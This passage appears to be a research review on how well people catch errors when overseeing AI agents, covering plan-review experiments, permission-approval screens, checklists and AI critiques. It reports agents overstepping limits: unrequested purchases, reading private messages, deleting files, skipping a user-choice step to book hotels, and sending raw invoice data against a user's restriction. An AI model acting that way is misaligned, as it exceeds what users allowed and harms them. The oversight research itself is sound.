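None of these experiments compared enough points to show whether performance declines gradually or suddenly. Baum and colleagues compared one small change with two large ones, and Fregnan and colleagues compared the first file with the last. The supposed drop beyond 400 lines is based on defects found per line, and a person who reads 300 lines an hour and tires after an hour would reach a similar limit. The code data also show no jump close to the threefold increase in error probability that THERP assumes when a list passes ten items.

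A gradual decline in detection is more plausible, and it probably starts well below 100%, since people miss a third of the errors even in short pieces of unfamiliar code. How fast detection falls should depend on the kind of error. Readers may catch almost the same share of wrong details in a longer plan if they spend the same time on every step, but that share will fall quickly if their total time is fixed. Conflicts between steps should become harder to find in either case, because the number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of steps. Length should matter less for missing steps, since they have no position in the list, although readers can easily assume that a plan of fifty steps includes a backup somewhere.

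It is also unclear where ordinary plans fall on this slope. A thirty-step plan has as few lines as the small change Baum and colleagues used. But one step can contain several details and set off hours of work, so a plan may be harder to check than its length suggests.

Rarity may matter as much as length. Moving the discount bug from the first file to the last raised the miss rate from 39% to 64%. Making cancers rare coincided with a rise in the miss rate from 12% to 30%. The two effects partly offset each other, because errors are less rare in longer plans. Conditions for inspection are worst when a long plan comes from an agent that is almost always right.

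## Experiments in which people reviewed AI plans

Studies of how people check code, mammograms and drug charts give only indirect evidence of how they will review an AI plan. Gaole He and colleagues tested this more directly by having 248 people work through six everyday tasks with an AI agent. Participants who could not change the agent's plans distrusted sound plans as often as flawed ones.

### Six everyday tasks

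The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, in a simulation with no real money or bookings. For each task, it wrote a plan of more than ten lines, counting sub-steps, and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could correct each action during the run, some could do both, and some neither. All participants had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

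The table shows the six plans and how participants who could not edit them responded. In the third column, the first figure is for the 63 people who had no control and the second is for the 64 who could correct actions later. The last column shows how often the task succeeded for the people with no control.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Distrusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one main step, so the agent makes only one | 11%, 20% | 0% |
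| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 21%, 11% | 78% |
| TV repair | A last step that none of the agent's tools can perform | 10%, 3% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | 6%, 3% | 95% |
| Flights | None | 13%, 16% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 19%, 19% | 6% |

The six figures for flawed plans and the six for sound plans each add up to 76, so on average 12.7% of participants distrusted a plan, whether it was flawed or sound. If distrusting a plan counts as rejecting it, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, and these reviewers' rejections would be no better than chance at identifying flawed plans.

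The exact tie is partly luck, since each average rests on 381 judgements and a real difference of about five percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Three plans of each kind is also a small sample. But other results also suggest that trust depended little on a plan's quality. Across all 248 participants, the correlation between the two was only 0.056, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust was more strongly related to how risky the task felt, with a correlation of −0.293, meaning that people tended to trust plans less when the task felt riskier. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious of them.

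### How far to trust the result

Participants were asked about the outcome, so they could notice a flaw in a plan and still expect the agent to succeed. That was a reasonable expectation for the credit card plan, since the agent succeeded 78% of the time despite the flaw. It was also reasonable to distrust the trip plan, even though the plan was sound, because the agent nearly always failed when carrying it out. Grouping the tasks by outcome may therefore be a fairer test. Participants distrusted 13.7% of the plans for the three tasks that usually failed (currency, TV repair and the trip) and 11.7% of the plans for the three that usually succeeded, so they were hardly better at predicting outcomes than at judging plans.

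A more serious objection is that an ordinary reader could hardly have noticed the flaws. The currency plan broke a formatting rule that allows one action per main step, but a human assistant given the same plan would simply have made both transactions. Participants could find fault with the other two plans only if they knew what the agent's tools could do, for instance that the agent couldn't pay off a card from the last five digits of its number. These flaws were more like the missing backup in the database move, which also takes outside knowledge to notice, than like the wrong year in step 5. Ghosh and colleagues, who tested prompts that make reviewers think, planted more ordinary errors such as missing and misordered steps.

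Participants also had little incentive to be suspicious. They earned a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but nothing for a justified doubt. Many seem to have judged the plans by how they looked. One participant who could edit the plans mostly left them alone because "they looked fine", but later thought that a couple had clearly needed another look.

The 87% miss rate is therefore better evidence about flaws that depend on how an agent works, and a poor estimate of how many wrong dates or amounts a reader would overlook. Newer agents would probably handle both currency transactions correctly, but they also write more polished plans, so readers who judge by polish will find it even harder to spot the flawed ones.

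### Harm from editing sound plans

In an experiment by He and colleagues, letting people edit the AI's plans made the plans slightly worse on average. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5, and the mean grade was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it.

| Task | Original plan | After editing, automatic run | After editing, user could correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
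| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Only the currency plan improved. A minority of participants noticed the crowded step and split it in two, which raised the success rate from zero to 10% in one group and 13% in the other.

Marks for sound plans fell partly because a plan that already has the top mark can only stay the same or get worse. A lower mark also didn't always make a plan less likely to succeed. Editing barely changed the success rate for flights when participants could correct actions (91% without editing and 90% with it). But it did harm the alarm plan, which had needed no changes. Success there fell from 95% to 75% when the run was automatic, and from 89% to 82% when participants could correct actions.

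Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also removed everything listed under it, and the editor had no undo function, which participants asked for. Some also complained that the plans were too detailed, and a reader who finds a plan too long may cut lines that the agent needs. In the database move, an owner who dislikes closing the shop on a Saturday might delete step 3, the maintenance page, and customers would then place orders that never reach the new server.

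Whether editing is worthwhile depends on how many plans are flawed. Averaged over both editing groups, sound plans lost 0.37 points and flawed plans gained 0.02. At those rates, editing would lower average quality unless nearly every plan was flawed. If every flaw were as easy to repair as the one in the currency plan, which gained 0.35 points, the gains and losses would cancel out when about half the plans were flawed. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, about a quarter of GPT-5's plans were flawed. These calculations give equal weight to a point lost and a point gained, which is wrong when a flaw would cause serious harm, such as deleting a database.

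Editing didn't improve participants' judgement either, although He and colleagues had expected that working on a plan would make people more critical of it. The share of correct trust judgements was about 50% in all four groups. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

### A sound plan with a bad outcome

The plan for the trip to Japan, which earned the top mark, told the agent to draw up possible itineraries, ask the user to choose one and then book hotels. When carrying out the plan, the agent usually chose the first itinerary itself and booked hotels for that route, although only the second itinerary matched the request. Reviewers could not have detected this error by reading the plan, because the plan included the step that the agent skipped.

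Participants who could approve or stop each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with a wrong result. To correct the agent, they had to compare the chosen route with a request that listed seven attractions, a fixed date for one of them, arrival and departure times, and a limit on hotel prices.

The trip was an extreme case of a common problem. Across all the tasks, 717 runs started from a plan with the top mark, and 235 of them (33%) produced a wrong result. The agent filled in a wrong value, such as the route number, in 49% of these failures, produced no valid action in another 49%, and chose the wrong action in the rest. Even a perfect plan reviewer could not have prevented these mistakes, though a newer model would make fewer of them.

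### AI specialists repairing plans

Crowdworkers on a simulated errand may be careless readers. In a smaller study, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, Zeyu He, Kim and colleagues (2026), from Penn State University and the company Megagon Labs, observed 13 staff of an industrial research laboratory. These participants knew the technology well and were told to fix the plans. (Gaole He, who led the experiment on everyday tasks, is a different researcher.) In a multi-agent system, a central planner divides a job among several specialised agents. The participants saw each plan as a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, which showed the result that each step passes to the next.

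Each participant worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in a Harry Potter book or the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. The starting plans could contain errors. Participants could run single steps, inspect the results and revise the plan before giving an answer. They spent about eight minutes on each question. For half the questions, they could revise the plan only by editing single steps or having the planner rewrite the whole plan. For the other half, they could also have the planner rewrite a selected part, or merge and split steps automatically.

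Participants reached a correct answer 71% of the time with the basic tools (37 of 52 attempts) and 63.5% of the time with the advanced ones (33 of 52). The difference is too small to show that the advanced tools did harm, but there is no sign that they helped, although participants found them less tiring. Similarly, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

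These success rates don't measure how often people caught errors in the plans, because an agent could still make a mistake while carrying out a repaired plan. The finished plans had on average 2.9 and 2.8 of the three steps the researchers considered essential, so most of the wrong answers must have come from details, the connections between steps, or the agents' own work.

Ten of the 13 participants went through the plan before running anything, and three ran it early to see what went wrong. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes. He, Kim and colleagues noticed that people checked intermediate results carefully at first, but in the second half of a session often accepted answers that merely looked plausible. They didn't measure this decline, so the study doesn't show how quickly attention fades. But it happened even to people who had said beforehand that they usually verify what a language model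 tells them.

Even after a reviewer finds an error, the AI can fail to fix it. In a separate test without human reviewers, the researchers damaged working plans for arithmetic problems and gave a language model correct instructions for undoing the damage. The repaired plans produced the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, and 54.5% of the time when it saw and rewrote only the affected part. When the damage was a missing step, the figures were 86% and 13%. An owner who spots the missing backup and asks for one should therefore read the new plan as well, particularly if the agent has revised only a few lines.

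In the same study, newer models produced far fewer flawed plans. On 200 fairly simple questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 plans that were faulty or unreadable, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and GPT-5-mini produced five. The overall logic was usually fine, and most of the faults were wrong links between steps or steps that expected a different input from the one they received. A reader can find such a fault only by comparing steps with each other, and would have to read 40 of GPT-5-mini's plans on average to find a faulty one.

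### Plans compared with other forms of oversight

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites on a person's behalf, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve to the same degree.

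This is the most encouraging result for plans, but it doesn't show that people are good at finding errors in them. The agent may have misbehaved less because participants removed bad steps, or because an agent strays less when it has an agreed plan. Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' accounts that to stop an action, people had to recognise that they needed to make a decision, as well as have a button to press. The trip to Japan is consistent with this, since choosing the itinerary looked like another routine step.

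### Approving actions one at a time

People are much better at telling good from bad when the error is visible in the item itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, meaning that nobody had asked for them. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

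One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
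|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model filters first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach and only 6% of the necessary actions, taking about eight seconds per action. They could tell the two apart, unlike the participants who judged whole plans in the study by He and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the tasks and errors differed, but they probably did better because each request described one action in plain language and they only had to decide whether it belonged to the day's tasks. An unnecessary step in a plan should be about as easy to recognise if the reader gives each line the same attention.

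The results also depend heavily on the individual action. In the group that decided everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

The filter allows a small test of the idea that people miss more errors when errors are rare. Overreach made up 39% of the requests in the first group and 70% in the second, so if the idea held here, the second group would have missed less of it. The second group missed slightly more, though the difference could be chance. Both shares are far above the 1% at which radiologists missed more cancers, so the effect may not appear in this range.

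Setting rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than deciding every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It also blocked about 14.5 points less than the filter, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked later, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

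Some of the high approval rate comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it. Selection can't explain the lower overall blocking, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. People who have just set rules may feel already protected, but this can't be tested with Yan's data. If they do, someone who expects the agent to ask again during the run may also read its plan less carefully. Participants did not notice the weaker protection, as they reported a high sense of control in all three groups.

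The study's results call for some caution because nothing was at stake in an exercise of about 11 minutes, and because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group that set rules. Among participants recruited before then, the gap between setting rules and deciding every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

### Experts and longer tasks

Studies of experienced users provide more evidence about how they work than about how many errors they catch. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. These developers set limits beforehand, worked on plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Interviews can't show what share of errors they caught. The laboratory staff who repaired multi-agent plans were experts in AI but not in university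 fees or basketball, so their results don't show how well a database administrator would review the plan for the database move.

Expertise may also help less with a plan than with finished work. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often decided whether to check an agent's work further by seeing whether it visibly functioned, and they said that failures made them pay attention again. A plan that hasn't run provides neither signal, so even the administrator would have to imagine the order counts not matching in step 10.

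A long task can be checked in several small reviews instead of one big one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people who confirmed an agent's work only at the end dealt with errors by going back through the whole history from the beginning, and they wanted checkpoints along the way. They didn't want one at every step, because then, as one participant put it, "I'd rather do it myself". They were content with fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate. The researchers therefore base the timing of checks on the agent's accuracy and on how long it takes to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo the work.

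Checkpoints could help people catch some errors that are hard to see in a plan but easy to see in a result. If the database agent had to stop before step 9 and show the number of orders on each server, the owner would see in time that the counts didn't match, even if they had missed both the wrong year and the swapped steps.

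## Review formats that have been tested

Some review formats change what people do while they check an agent's work, rather than when they check it, as checkpoints do. For example, reviewers may have to answer a question about a step or compare the plan with a list. The most direct test of these formats used six-step AI plans with deliberately inserted errors. The rest of the evidence comes from studies of finished agent runs, single actions, cockpits, court files and code.

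### Questions about the plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions meant to interrupt a quick, trusting read. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or restructuring council meeting minutes, 214 participants saw an AI's plan and the draft based on it, then rated how ready the work was. Most then answered a question about the plan before rating the work again and writing feedback. Two plans were sound, one had a wrong step, one was missing a step, and one had irrelevant steps.

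One group had to pick a step and identify the AI's likely assumption behind it, either by choosing from a short list written by GPT-4o or by typing their own. In the database move, the assumption behind step 5 might be that nobody needs orders from before 2021, which the owner knows is false. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

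The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often (χ² = 10.25, corrected p = 0.008). Neither differed significantly from the group with no question, so the experiment is evidence that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but not that either is better than no question. The effect size (V = 0.19) means the gap between the two groups was at most about 19 percentage points. It also implies that the test treated 285 judgements by 95 people as independent, which probably makes the p-value too small.

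In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues use a statistical model to adjust for the task and for differences between participants. The groups' order is then the reverse of that in the main text, which makes the result harder to interpret. The last column below shows what the figures would mean if the model had counted mistakes instead of correct judgements.

| Group | Participants | Adjusted "accuracy" in the appendix | Accuracy if the model counted mistakes |
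|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 59 | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 60 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 50 | 58% | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues define the variable as correct judgements but interpret the assumptions group's low figure as fewer mistakes. The order in the last column matches the main text. If the variable actually counts mistakes, that would also explain why people look more accurate on flawed plans in the model but less accurate on them in the main text. The variable probably does count mistakes, but only the original data could confirm this. The appendix also gives both p = 0.002 and p = 0.33 for the difference between the assumptions group and the group with no question. The format is promising, but these inconsistencies leave its benefit unproven for now.

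Participants also had the finished draft, which contained every error in the plan, so some people may have found the error there. Someone who approves a plan before it runs has no draft to check. In a separate interview study with 12 people, five concentrated on the draft and only four read the plan first. The questions led people to go back to steps they had not examined.

The questions did not significantly increase the tasks' mental load. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. User ratings are therefore a poor way to choose between these formats.

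The assumptions question misses omitted steps, such as the backup in the database move, because it is asked only about steps that are in the plan. It could expose the swapped steps if asked about step 9, since deleting the old copy only makes sense if the new one is complete.

### Lists of requirements and assumptions

A reviewer can also check the work against a list of requirements. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of this format, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browses the web to answer questions or carry out errands.

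In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it. Only three of the participants affected noticed.

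The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
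| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these results. Even so, the flowchart's poor result is discouraging because a flowchart of actions looks much like a plan. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a plan shows little besides the process.

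In the third study, the researchers compared the full record of the run with the same record plus the requirements and assumptions. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the additions, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from false alarms, which fell from two to none.

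With the new display, participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 without it. But the display also made people more confident in their mistakes. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the display and 3.6 without it.

The ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's account and ticked every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even those that weren't. A list for plan review would be safer if somebody wrote it from the request before the agent produced a plan. "Copy every order since 2019" would then be on the list even if the agent put a different date in step 5.

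### The original request and the combined effect

An action can look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine to a reviewer who sees only the recipient and the file name.

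They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each person decided on 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions refused | Safe actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
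| The same facts, plus a sentence on their combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Detection rose by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last, while false alarms rose by 6 points. Reviewers therefore got better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, rather than just refusing more often. Most of the improvement came from extra information. After adjustment, the sentence on the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

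When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 actions with this sentence and seven of 30 without it. The sample is small, but these are the errors reviewers most need help with in a long plan. The sentences in the experiment were always accurate. In real use, software would have to work out the combined effect, and a reassuring sentence that left out the invoice data could do harm.

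The better screens took about twice as long as the short description. For someone who approves 50 actions a day, the last screen would take about 28 minutes and the first about 14. The extra time seems reasonable for actions that can't be undone, but long for routine edits.

Putting the original request next to the plan is the easiest lesson to apply to plan review. THERP's checker values also support using a written reference. In this experiment, a screen showing the original limits and a log of earlier steps had a measured benefit, but the two were not tested separately.

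### Checklists and reading roles

A checklist gives the reviewer particular things to look for. A specific checklist worked much better than a general one in the simulation that ISMP cites, but that result doesn't show what happens when people use the same list every day.

For *Cockpit Checklists*, a 1993 field study of how airline pilots use checklists, Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched accident and incident records. On some aircraft, the list to complete before starting the engines had as many as 76 items, and many pilots complained that they accidentally skipped items on long lists. Degani and Wiener did not set out to produce statistical estimates, so their study supports shorter lists but doesn't show how long is too long.

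Observers saw flight crews complete checklists without really checking. Some pilots reached for the card at night but left the light off and recited the items from memory. Others called out several items at once, or gave the right response before looking at the control. The crew of Delta Flight 1141 had not extended the flaps before its fatal takeoff, but the first officer still gave the correct reply to the "flaps" item less than a second after the call.

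Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer checklist items with the actual value instead of "checked" or "set". They also suggest dividing long lists into groups and putting the most critical items first, because interruptions become more likely as time passes. In the database move, the owner could write down the start dates from step 5 and from the request, which is harder to do without paying attention than ticking "dates checked". The check on deleting the old copy should come near the top of the review list, even though the deletion is step 9 of the plan.

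Reviewers can be given roles, with each looking for one class of fault, such as missing functions. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested this in a 1995 experiment in which 48 graduate students inspected software requirements in teams of three. Reviewers with roles found more faults than those with a general checklist or no particular method, and those with a checklist did no better than those with no method. Later replications had mixed results on whether roles help.

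One person could compare every detail of an AI plan with the request while another looked only for missing steps. This would make the two reviews less dependent on each other. It would also take a second person's time, and a small business may not have anyone suitable.

### Listing the steps before seeing the plan

Cockpit procedures also show the value of doing the work before reading the checklist. In the most common method that Degani and Wiener describe, pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then use the checklist to verify what they did. In the other method, they follow the checklist item by item as they set up the aircraft. This is quicker, but they don't check their work afterward, so a skipped item can easily go unnoticed.

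An owner who goes straight to the AI plan is in a similar position to the crew that follows the list. Listing the main steps before reading the plan, as suggested earlier for a second reader, could expose the missing backup. It also helps people notice when they don't know enough to judge the plan. Someone who can't think of any steps beyond "copy the data" should probably ask for help.

Participants in the main experiments on AI plans, by Ghosh and colleagues and by Gaole He and colleagues, saw the AI's plan first, so these experiments do not test whether it helps reviewers to reason through the task beforehand. The closest evidence comes from teaching. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Majeed Kazemitabaar and others in which novice programmers had to explain their reasoning before they received AI-written code. This kept the learners engaged and discouraged passive copying, but engagement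 does not show how often people catch errors.

The format would take a lot of effort if people used it for everything, and delegating a task is less attractive when they have to plan it first. A rough list of five or six steps might be enough for most plans, because the list is meant to expose large omissions.

### Approving a plan in parts

A person who approves a plan in parts has fewer steps to compare at a time. But the relevant experiments used single actions or other kinds of work, and none compared approving a whole plan with approving the same plan in parts.

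Those experiments suggest that the effect depends on whether the error can be seen from a single action. Yan's participants, who approved an assistant's actions one by one, could usually recognise an unrequested action without knowing about any other step. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, two-thirds of the unsafe actions looked acceptable in isolation, and people who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of all unsafe actions.

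Splitting a plan should therefore help reviewers find unnecessary steps and wrong details, but it could hide conflicts between parts. If the owner approved steps 1 to 9 of the database move on one screen and steps 10 to 12 on the next, they would never see the deletion and the comparison together. A better division would keep steps that affect the same data on one screen and show a summary of the parts already approved.

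People found more errors in mathematical solutions when they could work through the steps interactively. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) compared ordinary step-by-step solutions from a language model with three interactive versions. People detected 73.5% of errors in the ordinary text, 80.6% in interactive text, 82.5% in an interactive program and 85.6% in an interactive graph.

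This seems to conflict with the flowchart's poor result for web agents. A likely explanation is that a step in a calculation contains most of what the reader needs to check it, while a box in a flowchart of web searches doesn't show what the agent overlooked. Plans contain both kinds of step, so a graph might show that the deletion comes before the comparison, but not that the shop opened in 2019.

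Help with parts of a problem can also make people less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw an AI model's two leading answers to a question with people who got help based on subtasks. On questions that the model had answered correctly, the subtask group was 25.1 percentage points less accurate than the group that saw the answers, and about eight points less accurate than people with no help.

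### AI critiques shown to the reviewer

Another option is to have an AI model read the plan first and point out possible errors. The person then decides which objections are right, and should still look for errors the model missed. A high detection rate for the model alone therefore doesn't show how well the person and the model will do together.

Models can find many errors without human help. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models judged sequences of household actions that people had recorded in a simulator. In one pass, the models found 68% to 80% of the faulty or missing actions, and 85% to 100% of their objections were justified. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised the best detection rate to 90%. The models tended to miss inefficiencies that spanned many steps, such as picking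 up an object long before it was needed. No person reviewed the critiques, so these figures don't measure how well people find errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, while all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. If this pattern holds for plans, an AI critic will be least useful for errors like a missing backup. Litvak did not count false alarms, and pooling several systems would also give the reviewer more of them.

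Early studies found that adding human reviewers to a model brought little gain over the model alone. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people who worked with OpenAI's critic models caught about as many bugs as the critics did by themselves, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Having fewer false alarms is useful in plan review because an invented objection can lead someone to damage a sound plan.

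In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an AI-written review found no more planted issues than those who worked without one, although their reports listed more issues in total. Another group started from a review that already contained every planted issue, and these reviewers usually kept them all. Reviewers were willing to use good criticism, but the AI at the time didn't provide enough of it. Today's models are much better at finding bugs, so the first result is probably out of date.

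*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking court cases in which a creditor asks to win because the debtor has not responded. The reviewer decides whether the file meets each legal requirement, and the assistant points to relevant passages. The assistant raised accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time per requirement by more than 25%. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were right, generally rose, with no sign that reviewers overlooked more.

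The largest gains were on details that people could compare with a document. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the last payment date and the legal time limit. An assistant that showed the request's start date beside step 5 would give reviewers a similar comparison, but it couldn't do this for the missing backup because there is nothing about a backup in the request.

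Critiques can also mislead people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, seeing the model's two leading answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, but only by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant. The model had low confidence on these questions, so a reliable human check would have been especially valuable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly reports that people checking facts relied too much on a model's verdict when they also saw its reasoning or confidence.

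The contrast with the court study suggests that a critic should start with the evidence and let the person judge the plan. A reader can easily verify "The request gives 2019 and step 5 gives 2021", but may stop looking for errors after reading "I found no serious problems". This is an inference, because no single experiment compared these two kinds of critique on the same plans.

Extra material also takes time to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which showing reviewers AI-written fixes made reviews take 5.5% longer, because engineers felt responsible for checking the fixes as well as the original code. Collapsing the fixes, so that reviewers could choose whether to open them, removed the delay. A plan critic could similarly show each objection in one line and collapse the explanation.

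### Comparing the formats

The ratings in the last column are judgements about how well each result would carry over to checking long AI plans.

| Format | Measured effect | Kind of task | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the plan assumes | Less overreliance than with a what-if question, but no significant difference from no question | Six-step AI plans shown with finished drafts | Weak: direct, but the analysis contradicts itself |
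| Listing requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with or without the list; less time to catch errors, more confidence in mistakes | Finished web-agent runs | Weak: 12 people in the controlled study |
| Showing the original limits and earlier steps | Detection up from 45% to 68%, false alarms up from 8% to 13% | Single agent actions | Moderate |
| Adding a sentence on the combined effect | Detection up from 68% to 76%, possibly by chance | Single agent actions | Weak |
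| Specific checklist | Detection up from 15% to 80% for one kind of error | Simulated drug checks | Moderate for errors on the list, none for others |
| Reading roles | More faults found in one experiment, mixed results in replications | Software requirements | Weak |
| Listing the steps first | No detection rate | Cockpit procedures and programming lessons | Very weak: mainly an analogy |
| Approving a plan in parts | No direct comparison with approving the whole plan | Single agent actions | Very weak |
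| Interactive steps | Detection up from 73.5% to between 80.6% and 85.6% | AI solutions to maths problems | Moderate for calculations, weak for plans |
| AI critique or evidence | From no gain in planted issues found to about half as many errors on some details | Code and court files | Moderate for details with a source, weak for omissions |

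## Records of agents in use

Plan review can prevent a failure only if the error is already in the plan when the person reads it. Records of failed runs give a rough idea of how often that is true. Logs and surveys also show how often people approve what agents propose, but an approval rate is weak evidence of how many errors people miss.

### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs to the earliest fault that led to the failure. Most of the runs came from teams of AI agents answering questions that required web searches and other tools.

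| What the agents were doing when the fault entered | Runs |
|---|---|
| Taking on the task (for example, a manager agent passed on a garbled question) | 13 |
| Choosing a plan, an action or who should do it | 24 |
| Carrying out a step | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking, recovering or finishing | 14 |

A perfect reviewer could have caught 37 of the 95, or 39%, if every fault from taking on the task or choosing what to do had been visible in a written plan. With so few runs, chance alone could shift that figure by ten percentage points either way.

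The classification adds more uncertainty. In 56 runs (59%), the fault lay in a plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop. This is a more generous limit, because it includes plans that agents revised mid-run and stopping rules that a written plan may not mention. But some of the 24 faulty choices also came mid-run, after a person would have approved the plan. Human review of any kind would have reached the fault in only 31 runs (33%).

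Removing the first fault would not always have saved the run, because in 34 runs a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure. If second faults were equally common whatever the first fault was, and plan review did not catch them, a perfect reviewer would have saved only about 24 runs, or 25%.

A reasonable upper limit is therefore about 40% of failures, though anything from 25% to 60% is defensible. The true figure is probably in the lower half of that range, because the method looks for the earliest fault, which biases it towards planning. People had also labelled 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these they placed the decisive mistake later than the language model placed the first fault. The researchers report checking by hand only the 11 runs where the order was reversed. The agents also worked without a user, so the estimate may not apply to someone supervising a coding agent.

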